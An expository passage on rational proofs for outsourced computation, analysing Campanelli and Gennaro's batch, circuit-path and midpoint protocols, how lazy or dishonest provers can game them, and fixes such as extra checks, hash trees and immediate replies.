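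Under the Unique Inner State Assumption, an answer that received a share γᵢ of the honest cost is correct with probability at most γᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)ε. The verifier is equally likely to pick any answer, so the chance of collecting *R* is at most the average of these bounds, which is γ + (1 − γ)ε, where γ is the average share. The scheme therefore meets the condition. The bound does not depend on how the prover divides its effort within the batch. For example, a prover that solves 50 out of 100 problems and sends arbitrary answers for the rest collects *R* about half the time, for half the cost.

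The verifier solves one problem per batch. If it can do, on average, only 1% of an honest prover's work per problem, it needs batches of at least 100 problems. The scheme doesn't help a verifier with a single problem, because it would have to solve that problem itself.

The assumption also fails for yes/no questions. A coin toss is right half the time, so a batch of 100 coin tosses collects *R* half the time. Suppose a toss takes a thousandth of the effort of an honest answer. With the effort of one honest batch, a prover can send 1,000 batches of tosses and expect 500*R* instead of *R* (own calculation). If 90% of the right answers are "no", always answering "no" raises the expected reward to 900*R*. Campanelli and Gennaro note that their version of the assumption needs a large set of possible answers, and yes/no questions have only two.

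Adding the hash of the inner state would fix this, because the prover then has to match 160 bits instead of one. The verifier already recomputes one problem in full, so comparing the hashes takes little extra computation.

### Ties

In their 2017 paper, Campanelli and Gennaro say the definition means that a prover that invests less than the honest one must collect a smaller reward. The inequality is weaker than this, because it also allows the rewards to be equal.

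In the written-gates scheme, a prover with a budget for one circuit can write half the gates of each of two circuits. It collects each reward half the time, so it expects *R* in total, the same as for one honest answer (own calculation). It could also write 1% of the gates of each of 100 circuits and still expect *R*. The verifier would then pay as much on average for 100 useless fragments as for one correct answer.

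In a tie, the one advantage of honest work is that it is certain to pay *R*, so a prover that dislikes risk would choose it. But the lazy provers that Chen and colleagues consider ignore even small gains, so a tie gives them no reason to work.

More checks break the tie in favor of honest work. If the verifier makes two independent gate checks and pays only when both pass, a half-written circuit collects *R* a quarter of the time. Two such circuits together earn *R*/2 on average, less than the *R* for one complete circuit. With *t* checks, a prover with effort share γ collects *R* with probability at most γ^*t*, so leaving out the last 1% of the gates saves 1% of the effort but loses about *t*% of the reward (own calculation).

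The same change helps with batches. The table assumes that the verifier recomputes several different answers from each batch and pays *R* only if all match. The batch grows with the number of checks, which keeps the verifier's work at 1%. Both prover columns show the total payment a prover can expect for the effort of answering one batch honestly, where the honest batch earns *R*. A coin toss again takes a thousandth of the effort of an honest answer (own calculation).

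| Answers recomputed | Batch size | Two half-finished batches, long answers | 1,000 batches of coin tosses, yes/no answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1.00*R* | 500*R* |
| 2 | 200 | 0.50*R* | 250*R* |
| 5 | 500 | 0.06*R* | 31*R* |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.002*R* | 0.98*R* |

Two checks are enough to break the tie when answers are long. Yes/no answers need ten, and more if guessing takes even less computation or one answer is more common than the other. A verifier that can't use the hash, perhaps because providers run different software, can use larger batches instead, but an honest prover with a small error rate then loses its reward more often. A prover that gets 1% of its answers wrong by accident fails about 10% of batches when the verifier recomputes ten answers in each (own calculation).

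Adding checks does little to solve the problem of the circuit full of 0s. The prover has a 99.9% chance of passing each check, so the verifier would need about 6,900 checks to reduce the prover's chance of collecting *R* to one in a thousand (own calculation).

### Choosing an algorithm as a decision

A prover that decides how carefully to work is choosing an algorithm, and there is a general theory of such choices. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) describes traditional game theory as treating computation as free. Under that assumption, a player asked whether a number is prime should always work out the answer, however large the number.

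In Halpern and Pass's model, the work of computing an answer lowers the player's utility. In their example, a right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. The player chooses a program, formally a Turing machine, and the player's utility depends on both the payoff and the program's complexity, which can stand for running time, memory, or how hard the program is to find.

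The best program depends on how the numbers are chosen. Fewer than 4% of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime, so if every number in that range is equally likely, always answering "not prime" earns about $925 on average without any calculation. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, the same program earns nothing on average, and answering "pass" is better (own calculation). The effort-share test depends on the input distribution for the same reason.

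Another of their examples closely resembles the case of the prover that samples ten bits. An agent guesses a hidden bit from a series of unreliable signals and pays a little for each signal it reads. After a certain number, one more signal costs more than it adds to the expected prize, so the agent ignores the rest. If each signal is right 90% of the time and costs 2% of the prize, an agent that follows the majority does better with three signals than with one or five (own calculation). Halpern and Pass use this to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. Under Brier's rule, a prover with a queue has the same reason to stop reading early.

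In 2017, Campanelli and Gennaro suggested that this framework could describe rational proofs with costly computation, but they left the details open, including which cost models are realistic. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) distinguishes models that charge an agent for computation, an approach Rubinstein started, from models that limit how much it can do, which go back to Neyman. The choice between them matters especially for a queue. A charge fits a prover that can buy more computing at a fixed price, while a limit fits one with a budget.

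Halpern and Pass's framework can represent both. For a budget, the program would take the whole queue as its input, and the complexity function would penalize any program that exceeds the budget so heavily that no rational solver would choose it. Their prime-number example treats a deadline of 2²⁰ steps in much the same way. In these terms, sequential composability requires that a program that solves one problem honestly earn within ε of what the best program with the same budget earns.

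The framework also distinguishes what a prover could do from what it knows how to do. Halpern and Pass's agent acts on its beliefs about how fast and accurate each program is, and those beliefs may be false. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) lists the assumption that agents understand the cost of every machine as a topic for further work, and adds that calculating the relevant probabilities may itself be costly. Sequential composability, by contrast, covers every possible prover, including those that use shortcuts nobody has found yet.

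Provers may therefore work honestly under a scheme that fails the test, because they don't know a better strategy. That protection can disappear quickly. Once somebody had released the SETI@home software that did no computation, other volunteers could cheat by installing it.

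## A protocol for circuits

In the main protocol that Campanelli and Gennaro proposed in 2015, the verifier follows one random path through the circuit, from the output down to the input, and the prover states values only when the path reaches them. This protocol doesn't require trusted storage, as the written-gates scheme does, or a batch of problems, as recomputation does.

### One path from the output to the input

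Both parties know the circuit and can read the input. Every gate has two inputs, and the circuit's *depth* *d* is the number of gates on the longest path through it.

1. The prover evaluates the circuit and states the output.
2. It then states the two values that enter the last gate, and the verifier checks that this gate turns them into the stated output.
3. The verifier picks one of the two values at random. The prover has to back it up in the same way, by stating the two values that enter the gate it came from.
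4. The path continues down to a gate that reads the problem's input. There the verifier compares both stated values with the input itself.

The verifier pays *R* if every check passes and nothing if one fails.

Suppose a circuit adds the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. Four gates add the bits in pairs to get 1, 2, 1 and 1. Two more add those sums to get 3 and 2, and the last gate adds these to get the total, 5.

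Suppose the prover states a total of 6. To pass the first check, the sums it states for the two halves must add up to 6, so at least one of them must be false. It states 4 and 2. If the verifier picks the 2, which is true, the prover answers honestly from then on and collects *R*. If the verifier picks the 4, the prover needs two pairs that add up to 4, and it states 2 and 2. The second pair does add up to 2, so only the first sum is false. If the verifier picks the first pair, it finds the bits 1 and 0, which don't add up to 2, and pays nothing.

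The verifier catches a lying prover only if two coin tosses both go against the prover, which happens with probability 1/4. An honest prover always receives *R*, whereas under Brier's rule its payment depends on which bit the verifier reads.

### What a wrong answer costs the prover

Campanelli and Gennaro show that the verifier catches a wrong output from a circuit of depth *d* with probability at least 2⁻ᵈ. They prove this by induction, starting from the smallest circuits.

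- At depth 1, there is a single gate, and the verifier checks both of its inputs. A wrong output never passes.
- At depth *d*, suppose the output is wrong. If both stated inputs to the last gate were right, the gate would give the right output and the first check would fail. So at least one stated input is false. The verifier picks it at least half the time, and then faces a wrong output of a circuit whose depth is at most *d* − 1. By the previous step, that lie passes with a probability of at most 1 − 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾. Even if the liar always gets away with it in the other half of cases, its overall chance is at most ½(1 − 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾) + ½ = 1 − 2⁻ᵈ.

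For the eight-bit tree, this gives 1/8. The paper calls 2⁻ᵈ*R* the exact reward gap, but the verifier checks the bottom gate in full, so the path involves only *d* − 1 coin tosses. Starting the induction with no chance of missing an error at depth 1 gives 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾, which is 1/4 here, twice the published figure (own calculation). The published figure is still a valid lower bound.

Some false answers are easier to catch than others. Suppose the eight-bit tree consists of AND gates, so its output is 1 only if every bit is 1. If all the bits are 0 and the prover states 1, it has to claim a 1 on every wire, and the verifier catches it on any path. If only one bit is 0, the verifier catches the same false answer one time in four (own calculation).

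The verifier does little work. For a tree that adds 1,024 numbers, the prover states 21 values, and the verifier checks ten gates and reads two of the numbers (own calculation). The verifier also has to know which gates feed which. If the circuit has a simple wiring rule, it can work this out quickly, or the prover can name the next gate and the verifier can check that name against the rule. If this takes time *T* per gate, *r* repetitions of the protocol take time proportional to *r* · *d* · *T*. Campanelli and colleagues note that the prover has almost no extra work, since it only sends parts of the evaluation it has already done.

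The reward gap is about the same as in the scheme where the prover writes down every gate. With 1,023 gates, a random gate check catches a single false gate with probability 1/1,023, and the path check catches a false total with probability 1/512. But the prover sends only 21 values instead of 1,023, and nobody has to store the full set (own calculation).

### The circuit has to be shallow

The gap halves with every extra layer, so the protocol suits only circuits whose depth grows like the logarithm of the input size. The same function can have both suitable and unsuitable circuits. Adding the 1,024 numbers one at a time, for example, gives an unsuitable circuit, a chain of 1,023 gates. A dishonest prover can falsify the running total at each step, and the verifier finds the error only if it picks the running total about a thousand times in a row, which has a chance of less than one in 10³⁰⁰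 (own calculation).

Campanelli and colleagues show, for example, how to reshape polynomial evaluation into a shallow computation. The verifier first computes *t*, *t*², *t*⁴ and so on by repeatedly squaring the evaluation point *t*, which takes ten squarings for a degree of 1,024. A circuit can then build every power of *t* from these in parallel, multiply by the coefficients and add up the results in a tree. The circuit's depth is logarithmic in the degree, so the path protocol applies and the verifier's time is also logarithmic. They prove a stand-alone guarantee for this use.

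### The coin tosses have to be live

Each stage of the protocol needs a reply from the verifier, which is inconvenient on a blockchain. The standard way to avoid this exchange is the *Fiat-Shamir transform*, in which the prover hashes the messages so far and uses the result in place of the verifier's random choice. Campanelli and Datta show that the protocol's guarantee no longer holds under this transform.

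The first attack uses the AND of a long string of 1s. The prover prepares an honest proof that the output is 1 and sees which bits the verifier will read. It then changes one of the other bits to 0. The correct output is now 0, but the old proof still earns the full reward because the hash doesn't depend on the unread bits. Including a digest of the whole input in the hash stops this attack, but not a second one. In that attack, the prover fixes the input, then searches for a function and a false output that lead to choices that don't reduce the reward.

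These attackers choose the input or the function, which a verifier with its own problem to solve wouldn't allow. But a liar that can calculate the coin tosses in advance has an easier option. In the eight-bit example, it can try different false values until the path misses the lie, and each attempt has a three in four chance of success.

### Protecting against a queue takes too many repetitions

Even with live coin tosses, the guarantee so far is only stand-alone. On the 1,024-number tree, a liar can have a 511 in 512 chance of being paid, which meets the effort-share test only if lying takes almost as much work as answering correctly.

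The verifier can repeat the protocol *r* times and pay only if every path passes. Campanelli and Gennaro derive a condition under which this is enough against any prover. The Unique Inner State Assumption already limits how often a prover with effort share γ is right. When it is wrong, it collects *R* with a probability of at most (1 − 2⁻ᵈ)ʳ, so they require that figure to be no larger than γ. The least a prover can do is compute one gate, which is a share of 1/*C* when cost counts gates. The condition is therefore

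(1 − 2⁻ᵈ)ʳ ≤ 1/*C*.

For the tree with 1,023 gates and a depth of 10, this takes about 7,100 repetitions. The verifier would check 71,000 gates, while computing the whole circuit would take only 1,023. Using the exact figure of 2⁻⁹ for a single path halves the number of repetitions, which is still far too many (own calculation).

The condition is so demanding because it assumes that a prover that has computed one gate can lie as well as one that has computed nearly all of them. The successful liar in the eight-bit example knew the true values of the second half and the second pair. A better bound has to relate the chance of payment to how much of the circuit the prover has computed, and the paper gets one by restricting both the prover and the circuit.

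The prover must be *non-adaptive*, meaning it does all its computing before the checks begin. An adaptive prover can wait to see where the path goes and compute only what it needs there. The paper suggests preventing this by requiring immediate replies.

The circuit must be *regular*, meaning that it is arranged in layers and each gate takes its two inputs from two different gates in the layer directly below.

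### One deep part or whole layers

A non-adaptive prover that can evaluate only part of the circuit must choose which gates to compute. It could evaluate one deep subcircuit, such as the left half of the addition tree, or start at the bottom and compute as many complete layers as it can.

To compare such choices, Campanelli and Gennaro follow a random path down from the output until it reaches a subcircuit that the prover has computed completely. If that subcircuit is *i* layers high, they estimate the prover's chance of passing the check as at most 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. They then average over all paths to bound the prover's chance of being paid.

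They then argue by exchange that filling layers is best. Suppose the prover has computed some tall subcircuits and some short ones.

1. Take away the top gate of a tall subcircuit. Because the gate's inputs come from two different gates, this leaves two subcircuits that are one layer shorter.
2. Spend the saved effort on a gate that joins two short subcircuits of equal height into one that is a layer taller.
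3. Compare the two changes. The chance 1 − 2⁻ⁱ rises from 0 to 1/2 with the first layer, to 3/4 with the second, and by less each time. An extra layer therefore adds more to a short subcircuit than the tall one loses.

Repeating the exchange evens out the heights until the prover has computed whole layers. So a prover that can compute δ complete layers would collect *R* with probability at most 1 − 2^−δ per repetition.

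In the 1,024-number tree, the bottom three layers contain 512 + 256 + 128 = 896 of the 1,023 gates, or 87.6%. The bound on the chance of payment is 87.5%, so this prover narrowly passes the effort-share test. A second repetition lowers the bound to 76.6% (own calculation).

On a tree, the exchange produces no net gain or loss. The argument gives every subcircuit equal weight, but a random path is more likely to reach a tall one. Each gate adds 1/1,024 to the paper's bound wherever it is (own calculation). That alone would not be a problem, because filling layers would still be as good as any alternative.

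### A cheaper way to lie

The bound has a more serious fault. When the path enters a subcircuit whose value the prover has stated truthfully, the prover passes with probability 1, not 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. The prover also doesn't need to know the true value of a gate it is going to lie about.

Both points matter even in a small tree. Suppose the circuit adds eight numbers, too large for the prover to guess their sums. Before the checks begin, the prover computes only the sums of the first and third pairs, which takes two of the seven gates. It then states any total and any two half-sums that add up to it. Whichever half the verifier picks, the prover knows the true sum of one pair in it, so it states that sum and makes up the other to match the stated half-sum. The verifier picks the true pair sum with probability 1/2, and then every remaining check passes.

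This prover does 29% of the work and collects *R* 50% of the time. It can do this on three problems with less effort than one honest answer takes, for an expected reward of 1.5*R*. Under the paper's bound, it would never collect anything, because two gates don't fill the bottom layer (own calculation). So a single repetition isn't sequentially composable on this tree, even against non-adaptive provers.

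The lies always form one or more paths from the output down to the bottom layer, and the prover has to compute only the gates off those paths. For a given chance of payment, the prover computes the least by spreading the lies out so that their paths separate near the top, which leaves as many gates as possible uncomputed. The table compares this with filling layers in the 1,024-number tree (own calculation).

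| Chance of payment, one repetition | Gates when filling layers | Gates actually needed | Share of honest effort | Repetitions needed to pass the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 512 | 256 | 25.0% | 2 |
| 75% | 768 | 512 | 50.0% | 3 |
| 87.5% | 896 | 704 | 68.8% | 3 |
| 93.75% | 960 | 832 | 81.3% | 4 |
| 99.8% | 1,022 | 1,013 | 99.0% | 6 |

The last row describes a prover that lies along a single path and skips the ten gates on it. This prover determines how many repetitions the whole tree needs. In general, such a prover saves *d* gates out of 2ᵈ − 1, and the verifier catches it with probability 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ per repetition. The verifier therefore needs slightly more than *d*/2 repetitions (own calculation).

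With six repetitions, the verifier checks 60 gates instead of computing 1,023, and the test holds against non-adaptive provers that can't guess values. The protocol works as intended on a tree, but deeper trees need more repetitions.

### Values that a prover can guess

As in the written-gates scheme, the analysis breaks down if a prover can guess the values of gates it hasn't computed.

Counting 1s is a bad case. Suppose each of 1,024 bits independently has a 90% chance of being a 1. A prover that computes nothing can claim that every bit is a 1, giving a total of 1,024, halves of 512, and so on down to pairs that add up to 2. About 81% of the pairs do add up to 2, so with a single repetition the prover collects *R* 81% of the time for a total that is off by about 100. With six repetitions, it still collects *R* 28% of the time (own calculation).

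A designer should therefore check how predictable the intermediate values are, especially in the bottom layer, where the verifier compares them with the input. Sums of large random numbers are safe, but sums of a few bits and the outputs of most logic gates are not.

### Fourier transforms

The *fast Fourier transform* breaks a signal into its frequencies, and many volunteer computing projects use it. Campanelli and Gennaro apply their result to the circuit that computes a single frequency coefficient. For a signal with *n* samples, the bottom layer has *n*/2 gates, the next has *n*/4, and so on, down to a single gate at the top. The circuit is regular, and its layers shrink at the same rate as those of the addition tree.

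The paper concludes that a constant number of repetitions is enough for a signal of any length. Filling the bottom δ layers takes about 1 − 2^−δ of the gates, and this share grows as fast as the bound on the chance of payment. The theorem assumes a non-adaptive prover and the Unique Inner State Assumption for the signals the verifier sends.

The argument relies on the layer-filling bound, so it has the same flaw. The circuit has the shape of the addition tree, so the verifier again needs slightly more than half the depth in repetitions. For a signal with about a million samples, the verifier needs eleven repetitions and 220 gate checks, still far fewer than the roughly one million gates needed to compute the coefficient (own calculation). However, the theorem covers only one coefficient, and a full transform has as many coefficients as samples.

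### Adding an occasional recomputation

The paper's last result concerns two polynomials that the verifier knows only by their values at *n* points. The verifier wants the sum of the products of their matching coefficients. The circuit recovers the coefficients with two Fourier transforms, multiplies the matching pairs, and adds the products in a tree.

This circuit is regular too, but most of its gates are in the transforms, whose layers don't shrink. With *n* = 1,024, the transforms have 10,240 gates and the rest of the circuit has about 2,000. A prover that finishes the transforms and makes up everything else has done 83% of the work. By the paper's bound, its chance of payment could be as high as 99.9% per repetition (own calculation).

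For provers that don't finish the transforms, the paper relies on more repetitions. If the prover can fill a share *c* of the transform layers, about *n*ᶜ repetitions are enough, or about 32 when it can fill half of them. For provers that do finish, the paper relies on how little they save on each problem. Such a prover has to skip the last part of six problems to save enough effort for a seventh (own calculation). The paper counts fewer gates in the last part, so it puts the number at about log *n*, or ten.

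The verifier can therefore wait until it has the answers to *k* problems. It checks each answer with the path protocol, recomputes one in full, and pays *R* only if everything passes. A prover that always skips the last part of the computation gives wrong answers every time, so the recomputation exposes it. The verifier's work, averaged over the *k* problems, is still a small share of the prover's when *n* is large.

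The argument assumes that the prover uses the same strategy, at the same expected cost, on every problem in the group. It isn't clear that the scheme needs this assumption, or that it needs the path checks for a prover with a queue. Recomputing one answer in *k* already passes the effort-share test under the Unique Inner State Assumption, however the prover divides its effort. The path checks add a chance of catching a wrong answer that the verifier doesn't recompute.

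Campanelli and Gennaro suggest that equal effort would be plausible if the prover could be reset before each problem, so that it remembers nothing of the earlier ones. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), a paper on checking the work of AI systems stronger than their overseers, uses such a reset. Its verifier restores the prover to its initial state before each run and accepts only if every run passes. A false claim survives one run with a probability of at most 1/3, and because the runs are independent, it survives 26 with a probability of less than one in a trillion (own calculation). To reset the prover, the verifier must control the machine or program that does the computing, and it doesn't have that control over a volunteer's computer or an outside cloud provider.

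## A protocol for long programs, and provers who compute only what is checked

The circuit protocol fails on long chains of steps, such as adding 1,024 numbers one at a time. Many ordinary programs work this way, with each step starting from the result of the previous one. In their 2017 paper, Campanelli and Gennaro give a protocol for long programs of this kind that need little memory.

### Halving the run until one step is left

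A *configuration* of a running program records everything in memory, the program's place in its instructions and its position in the input. The configuration and the input together determine the next configuration, so a verifier who can look up the input can check a single step without knowing the rest of the run.

1. The prover runs the program. It sends the final configuration, which contains the answer, and the number of steps.
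2. The prover sends the configuration halfway through the run.
3. The verifier picks one of the two halves at random. The prover sends the configuration halfway through that half, and they continue in this way until only one step is left.
4. The verifier checks that step. If it is the first step of the run, the verifier also checks that it begins from the correct starting configuration.

The verifier pays *R* if the check passes and nothing if it fails. A stretch with an odd number of steps has no exact midpoint, so the prover sends the configurations on both sides of the middle step. The verifier checks that step and goes on to one of the halves. (The printed procedure tells the verifier to accept once this check passes. It should say "continue", because otherwise one valid step in the middle would be enough to collect *R*.)

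Suppose a program starts with the number 2. At each step, it squares its number, adds the next input and keeps the last two digits. With the inputs 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, it produces 7, 50, 4, 17, 94, 45, 27 and finally 35.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the result is 36 but truthfully states that the number after four steps is 17. If the verifier picks the first half, everything the prover says from then on is true, and the prover collects *R*. If the verifier picks the second half, the prover truthfully states 45 and then, if necessary, 27. The verifier has only a 1/8 chance of finding the lie, because it must pick the later half three times in a row to see that 27 doesn't lead to 36.

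The proof for a run of any length is the same as for circuits. If a claim about a stretch is false, then the claim about at least one of its halves is also false, and the verifier picks a half with a false claim with probability at least 1/2. For a run of *T* steps, where *T* is a power of 2, the verifier therefore catches a false result with probability at least 1/*T*. For the chain of additions, this is about one in a thousand, compared with less than one in 10³⁰⁰ under the circuit protocol.

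For a program that runs for *T* steps and uses *S* units of memory, the protocol takes about log *T* rounds. The prover sends about *S* · log *T* units of data, and the verifier needs time proportional to that amount to read them. For a run of a trillion steps, the verifier reads 41 megabytes if the program uses one megabyte of memory, and 41 gigabytes if it uses one gigabyte (own calculation).

The verifier reads only the part of the input that the checked steps use. The protocol covers every yes-or-no question that a program can answer in polynomial time. When the program's memory is small enough compared with the input, the verifier takes less time than reading the whole input would take. For programs whose memory grows only logarithmically with the input size, the protocol takes about log *n* rounds, compared with about log² *n* for an earlier protocol by Guo and colleagues. Campanelli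 and Gennaro also extend the protocol to programs that make random choices. The verifier sends the prover a short random string, and a pseudorandom generator stretches the string into as many random bits as the program needs.

### A prover that computes only the last step

The verifier may check only one step, and an adaptive prover can wait to see which step that will be. In a run of 1,024 steps, the prover can send made-up configurations until only two steps are left. It then computes the first of these and sends the result as the midpoint. The check passes if the verifier picks the first step, but fails if it picks the second, because the made-up configuration at the end doesn't follow from the midpoint. The prover therefore collects *R* half the time after computing only one step.

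Campanelli and Gennaro describe this attack and put the chance of payment close to 1, reasoning that the prover fails only if the verifier ends up checking against the starting configuration. That estimate is too high for configurations made up at random, but a prover can reach it with configurations that follow from one another. Suppose the rules let a program that finishes early stay in its final configuration for the remaining steps. The prover can then send the same finished configuration, containing any answer it likes, as every midpoint. Each step from "finished" to "finished" is valid, so only the first step of the run is false, and the prover collects *R* with probability 1,023/1,024.

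A verifier can stop this by rejecting any finished configuration that appears before the end. The prover can still raise its chance of passing above one in two by starting to compute earlier. With eight steps left, for example, it can compute the first four. If the verifier picks the last four, the prover computes the first two of those, and so on, so that it fails only one time in eight.

The table shows what these strategies earn a prover who has a budget of 1,024 steps and plenty of problems to work on, when each run has 1,024 steps (own calculation). It counts the finished-configuration strategy as one step of work.

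| Strategy | Average steps per problem | Chance of payment | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the whole program | 1,024 | 100% | 1*R* |
| Start computing with 64 steps left | 42.7 | 98.4% | 24*R* |
| Start computing with 8 steps left | 5.25 | 87.5% | 171*R* |
| Start computing with 2 steps left | 1 | 50% | 512*R* |
| Repeat a finished configuration | 1 | 99.9% | 1,023*R* |

Larger payments help only if the prover has a single problem. An honest run is more profitable than repeating a finished configuration only if *R* is at least about a million times the cost of a step, or a thousand times the cost of the whole run (own calculation).

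### Demanding immediate answers

One remedy, suggested in the 2015 paper, is to demand immediate replies and pay nothing for late ones. An honest prover then has to store every configuration of the run, because it can't know which ones the verifier will ask for. If it had only one problem and no time limit, it could recompute them on request.

Storing every configuration takes about *T* times *S* units of memory. A program that runs for a trillion steps in one megabyte would need a million terabytes (own calculation). The prover could save space by storing only every thousandth configuration, but it would then need time to compute up to a thousand steps before answering. The verifier would have to allow a careless prover the same amount of time.

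Campanelli and Gennaro also note that the network delay will probably be longer than the careless prover's computation. During a 50-millisecond round trip, a processor that performs a billion steps per second can compute 50 million steps, and the careless prover may need only one. Even without a network, finding a configuration in a large store can take longer than computing one step, so a time limit that stops the careless prover may also stop the honest one.

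A time limit therefore helps only if even the quickest useful way to cheat takes much longer than sending a message. That could be the case if, for example, each "step" took an hour to compute.

### Committing to the run in advance

The other remedy is for the prover to commit to all its configurations, using a *hash tree*, before the verifier makes any random choices. The prover hashes each configuration, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. It sends the root to the verifier. Later, it can show that a configuration was in the tree by sending it with one neighboring hash for each level, which takes ten or eleven hashes for about a thousand configurations. If a configuration doesn't match the root, the verifier pays nothing.

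A prover that could find two configurations with the same hash could show whichever one suited it. The tree therefore gives no protection against a prover with unlimited computing power, and the result is a rational argument rather than a rational proof. This matters little in practice, because finding such a pair for a 256-bit hash takes about 2¹²⁸ operations.

Once the prover has committed to the whole run, the verifier no longer needs the midpoints. It can pick one of the *T* steps at random, ask for the configurations before and after it, and check that step. It must also check that the committed run begins correctly and ends with the stated answer. This gives the same protection as following the midpoints, but the verifier reads only about two configurations for the random check instead of dozens. The scheme is essentially the one in which the prover writes down every gate, with a hash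 tree in place of trusted storage.

The prover also doesn't have to commit to every step. For the trillion-step program, it could save a configuration every billion steps and build the tree from those, which takes about a gigabyte of storage. The verifier then picks one of the 1,000 segments at random and reruns it, which is 0.1% of the whole computation. A prover that has computed 300 segments and made up the rest passes about 30% of the time (own calculation). The verifier does more work than under the midpoint protocol, but the honest prover's storage and hashing become manageable.

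### How easily a prover can guess configurations

Committing in advance stops a prover from waiting to see what the verifier will check, but the prover can still commit to configurations that it hasn't computed and that pass the check. For example, it takes only a few hashes to build a tree in which every configuration is the same finished one.

Campanelli and Gennaro therefore need a further assumption, which they call the *Hardness of State Guessing Assumption*. As printed, the assumption is that a prover working for *t* steps has only a small probability ε of producing more than *t* valid pairs of successive configurations. A pair is valid if the program's rules lead from the first configuration to the second in one step.

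This wording isn't quite strong enough for the theorem that follows. A prover might compute a single valid pair, *a* and *b*, and fill the whole run by repeating *a*, *b*. That is only one distinct pair, but if the step doesn't depend on changing input, every second position is valid, so the prover would pass about half the checks for one step of work. The assumption should therefore count positions: a prover that works for *t* steps can fill more than *t* of the *T* positions with valid steps only with probability ε.

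With this version, the proof is short. Suppose that a non-adaptive prover works for *t* steps and then fixes all its configurations.

1. Except with probability ε, at most *t* of the *T* steps in its run are valid.
2. The verifier's random choices lead to each step with probability 1/*T*, so it checks a valid one with a probability of at most *t*/*T*.
3. Even if the prover always passes in the exceptional case, its overall chance of collecting *R* is at most *t*/*T* + ε.

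Since *t*/*T* is the prover's effort share, this is the effort-share test for sequential composability. Campanelli and Gennaro describe the protocol as the first sequentially composable rational proof for a well-defined class of problems. The regular circuits in the 2015 result were a more limited case.

As with written gates, the bound allows a tie between honest and careless work, and checking two random steps instead of one breaks it.

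Whether the assumption holds depends on the program, and counting 1s is again a bad case. If each bit has a 90% chance of being a 1, a prover that reads none of the input can commit to a run where the count rises by one at every step. About 90% of those steps are valid, so it collects *R* about 90% of the time. With 66 random checks, its chance of collecting *R* falls to about one in a thousand (own calculation). The program in the first example is much harder to guess, at least if it keeps many more than two digits, because each number depends on all the inputs so far.

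A designer can test the assumption by writing a program that guesses configurations without doing the computation and counting how many of its steps pass. A high count shows that the scheme isn't safe with a single check, but a low count doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

### Using one rational proof inside another

The 2017 paper also contains a "composition theorem", which deals with a different problem from sequential composability. Suppose the verifier can check the answer to one problem, *f*, only if it knows the answer to another, *g*. It might get the answer to *g* from a second rational proof, but the prover could then lie about *g* to increase its reward for *f*. Campanelli and Gennaro prevent this by scaling down the payment for *f* until a lie about *g* loses more than it can gain. For example, if the proof for *f* pays at most 2 and the reward gap for *g* is 0.02, their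 formula multiplies the payment for *f* by 0.005. A lie about *g* then gains at most 0.01 on *f* and loses at least 0.02 on *g*. The scaling also shrinks the overall reward gap, since a gap of 0.02 for *f* becomes 0.0001 (own calculation). The theorem covers rewards for a single problem that contains another, without computing costs or a budget, so it doesn't show that a prover with a queue of problems will work honestly.

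### Replacing the verifier's choices with a hash

The Fiat-Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random choices with a hash, breaks the 2015 circuit protocol. Campanelli and Datta show that it also breaks a protocol by Azar and Micali for *threshold gates*, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their input bits are 1. In that protocol, the prover counts the 1s, and the verifier reads one bit and pays the prover by Brier's rule.

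The attack that changes an unread bit works here too. If the string has exactly enough 1s for the output to be 1, changing an unread 1 to a 0 makes the correct output 0, but a prover who sends the old proof still earns the same reward for claiming 1.

A digest of the whole string again prevents this, but the prover can still search for a suitable function. Campanelli and Datta consider a fixed string in which half the bits are 1. For each threshold it tries, the prover falsely claims that the gate outputs 1 and states a count equal to the threshold. It stops when the hash picks a bit that is 1. Each attempt has an even chance of success, so the prover almost always finds a threshold that works before it runs out.

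The prover can profit from cheating even without choosing the threshold. Suppose the verifier has fixed it at 600 for a string of 1,000 bits, of which 500 are 1. An honest prover states 500 and receives 1.5. A dishonest prover can try counts from 1,000 downward until the hash picks a 1, which takes two attempts on average. It then usually receives almost 2 for a wrong answer, about a third more than the honest prover (own calculation).

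Campanelli and Datta expect the problem to affect similar protocols, but they don't test the midpoint protocol, to which the attack carries over easily. A prover that makes up everything except the last computed step passes half the time when the verifier tosses coins live. If a hash determines the path instead, the prover can keep changing one of its made-up configurations until the path leads to the valid step. This takes about two attempts, and a time limit can't prevent it because the verifier sees only the finished proof.

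A hash tree helps, but the prover can still search for a favorable root. Suppose it has computed half the steps and made up the rest, and the root of the tree determines which step the verifier checks. The prover can keep changing a made-up configuration until the root points to a valid step, which again takes two attempts on average. If the root determines 20 steps and all of them have to be valid, the same prover needs about a million attempts. With the same 20 checks, a prover that has skipped only 1% of a long program needs only one or two attempts (own calculation). More checks can therefore make it impractical to skip much of the program, but skipping a small part remains possible unless the number of checks is high.

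### General programs and the limits of short proofs

The midpoint protocol requires long messages when a program uses a lot of memory, because each message is a full snapshot. Without cryptography, a better protocol could shorten the exchange only so far.

The 2017 paper derives two such limits from the same idea. In a rational proof, the conversation with the highest expected reward gives the correct answer. If the prover and verifier exchange only 20 bits, there are about a million possible conversations. The verifier could estimate the reward for each by running the payment rule many times, then take the answer from the best one, solving the problem without the prover. So only problems easy enough to solve this way can have rational proofs with very short conversations and large enough reward gaps.

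Campanelli and Gennaro apply this first to *NP*, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If every problem in NP had a rational proof with a conversation of polylogarithmic length, meaning at most a fixed power of the logarithm of the input size, then every such problem would have a randomized algorithm much faster than any now known. They also consider all problems solvable in polynomial time. If these had rational proofs with a fixed number of rounds, logarithmic communication and a verifier that ran in polylogarithmic time, then randomized parallel computers could solve all of them extremely fast, which most researchers think unlikely. Longer conversations might still work, and the paper leaves open whether every problem solvable in polynomial time has a rational proof whose verifier takes less time than reading the input would.

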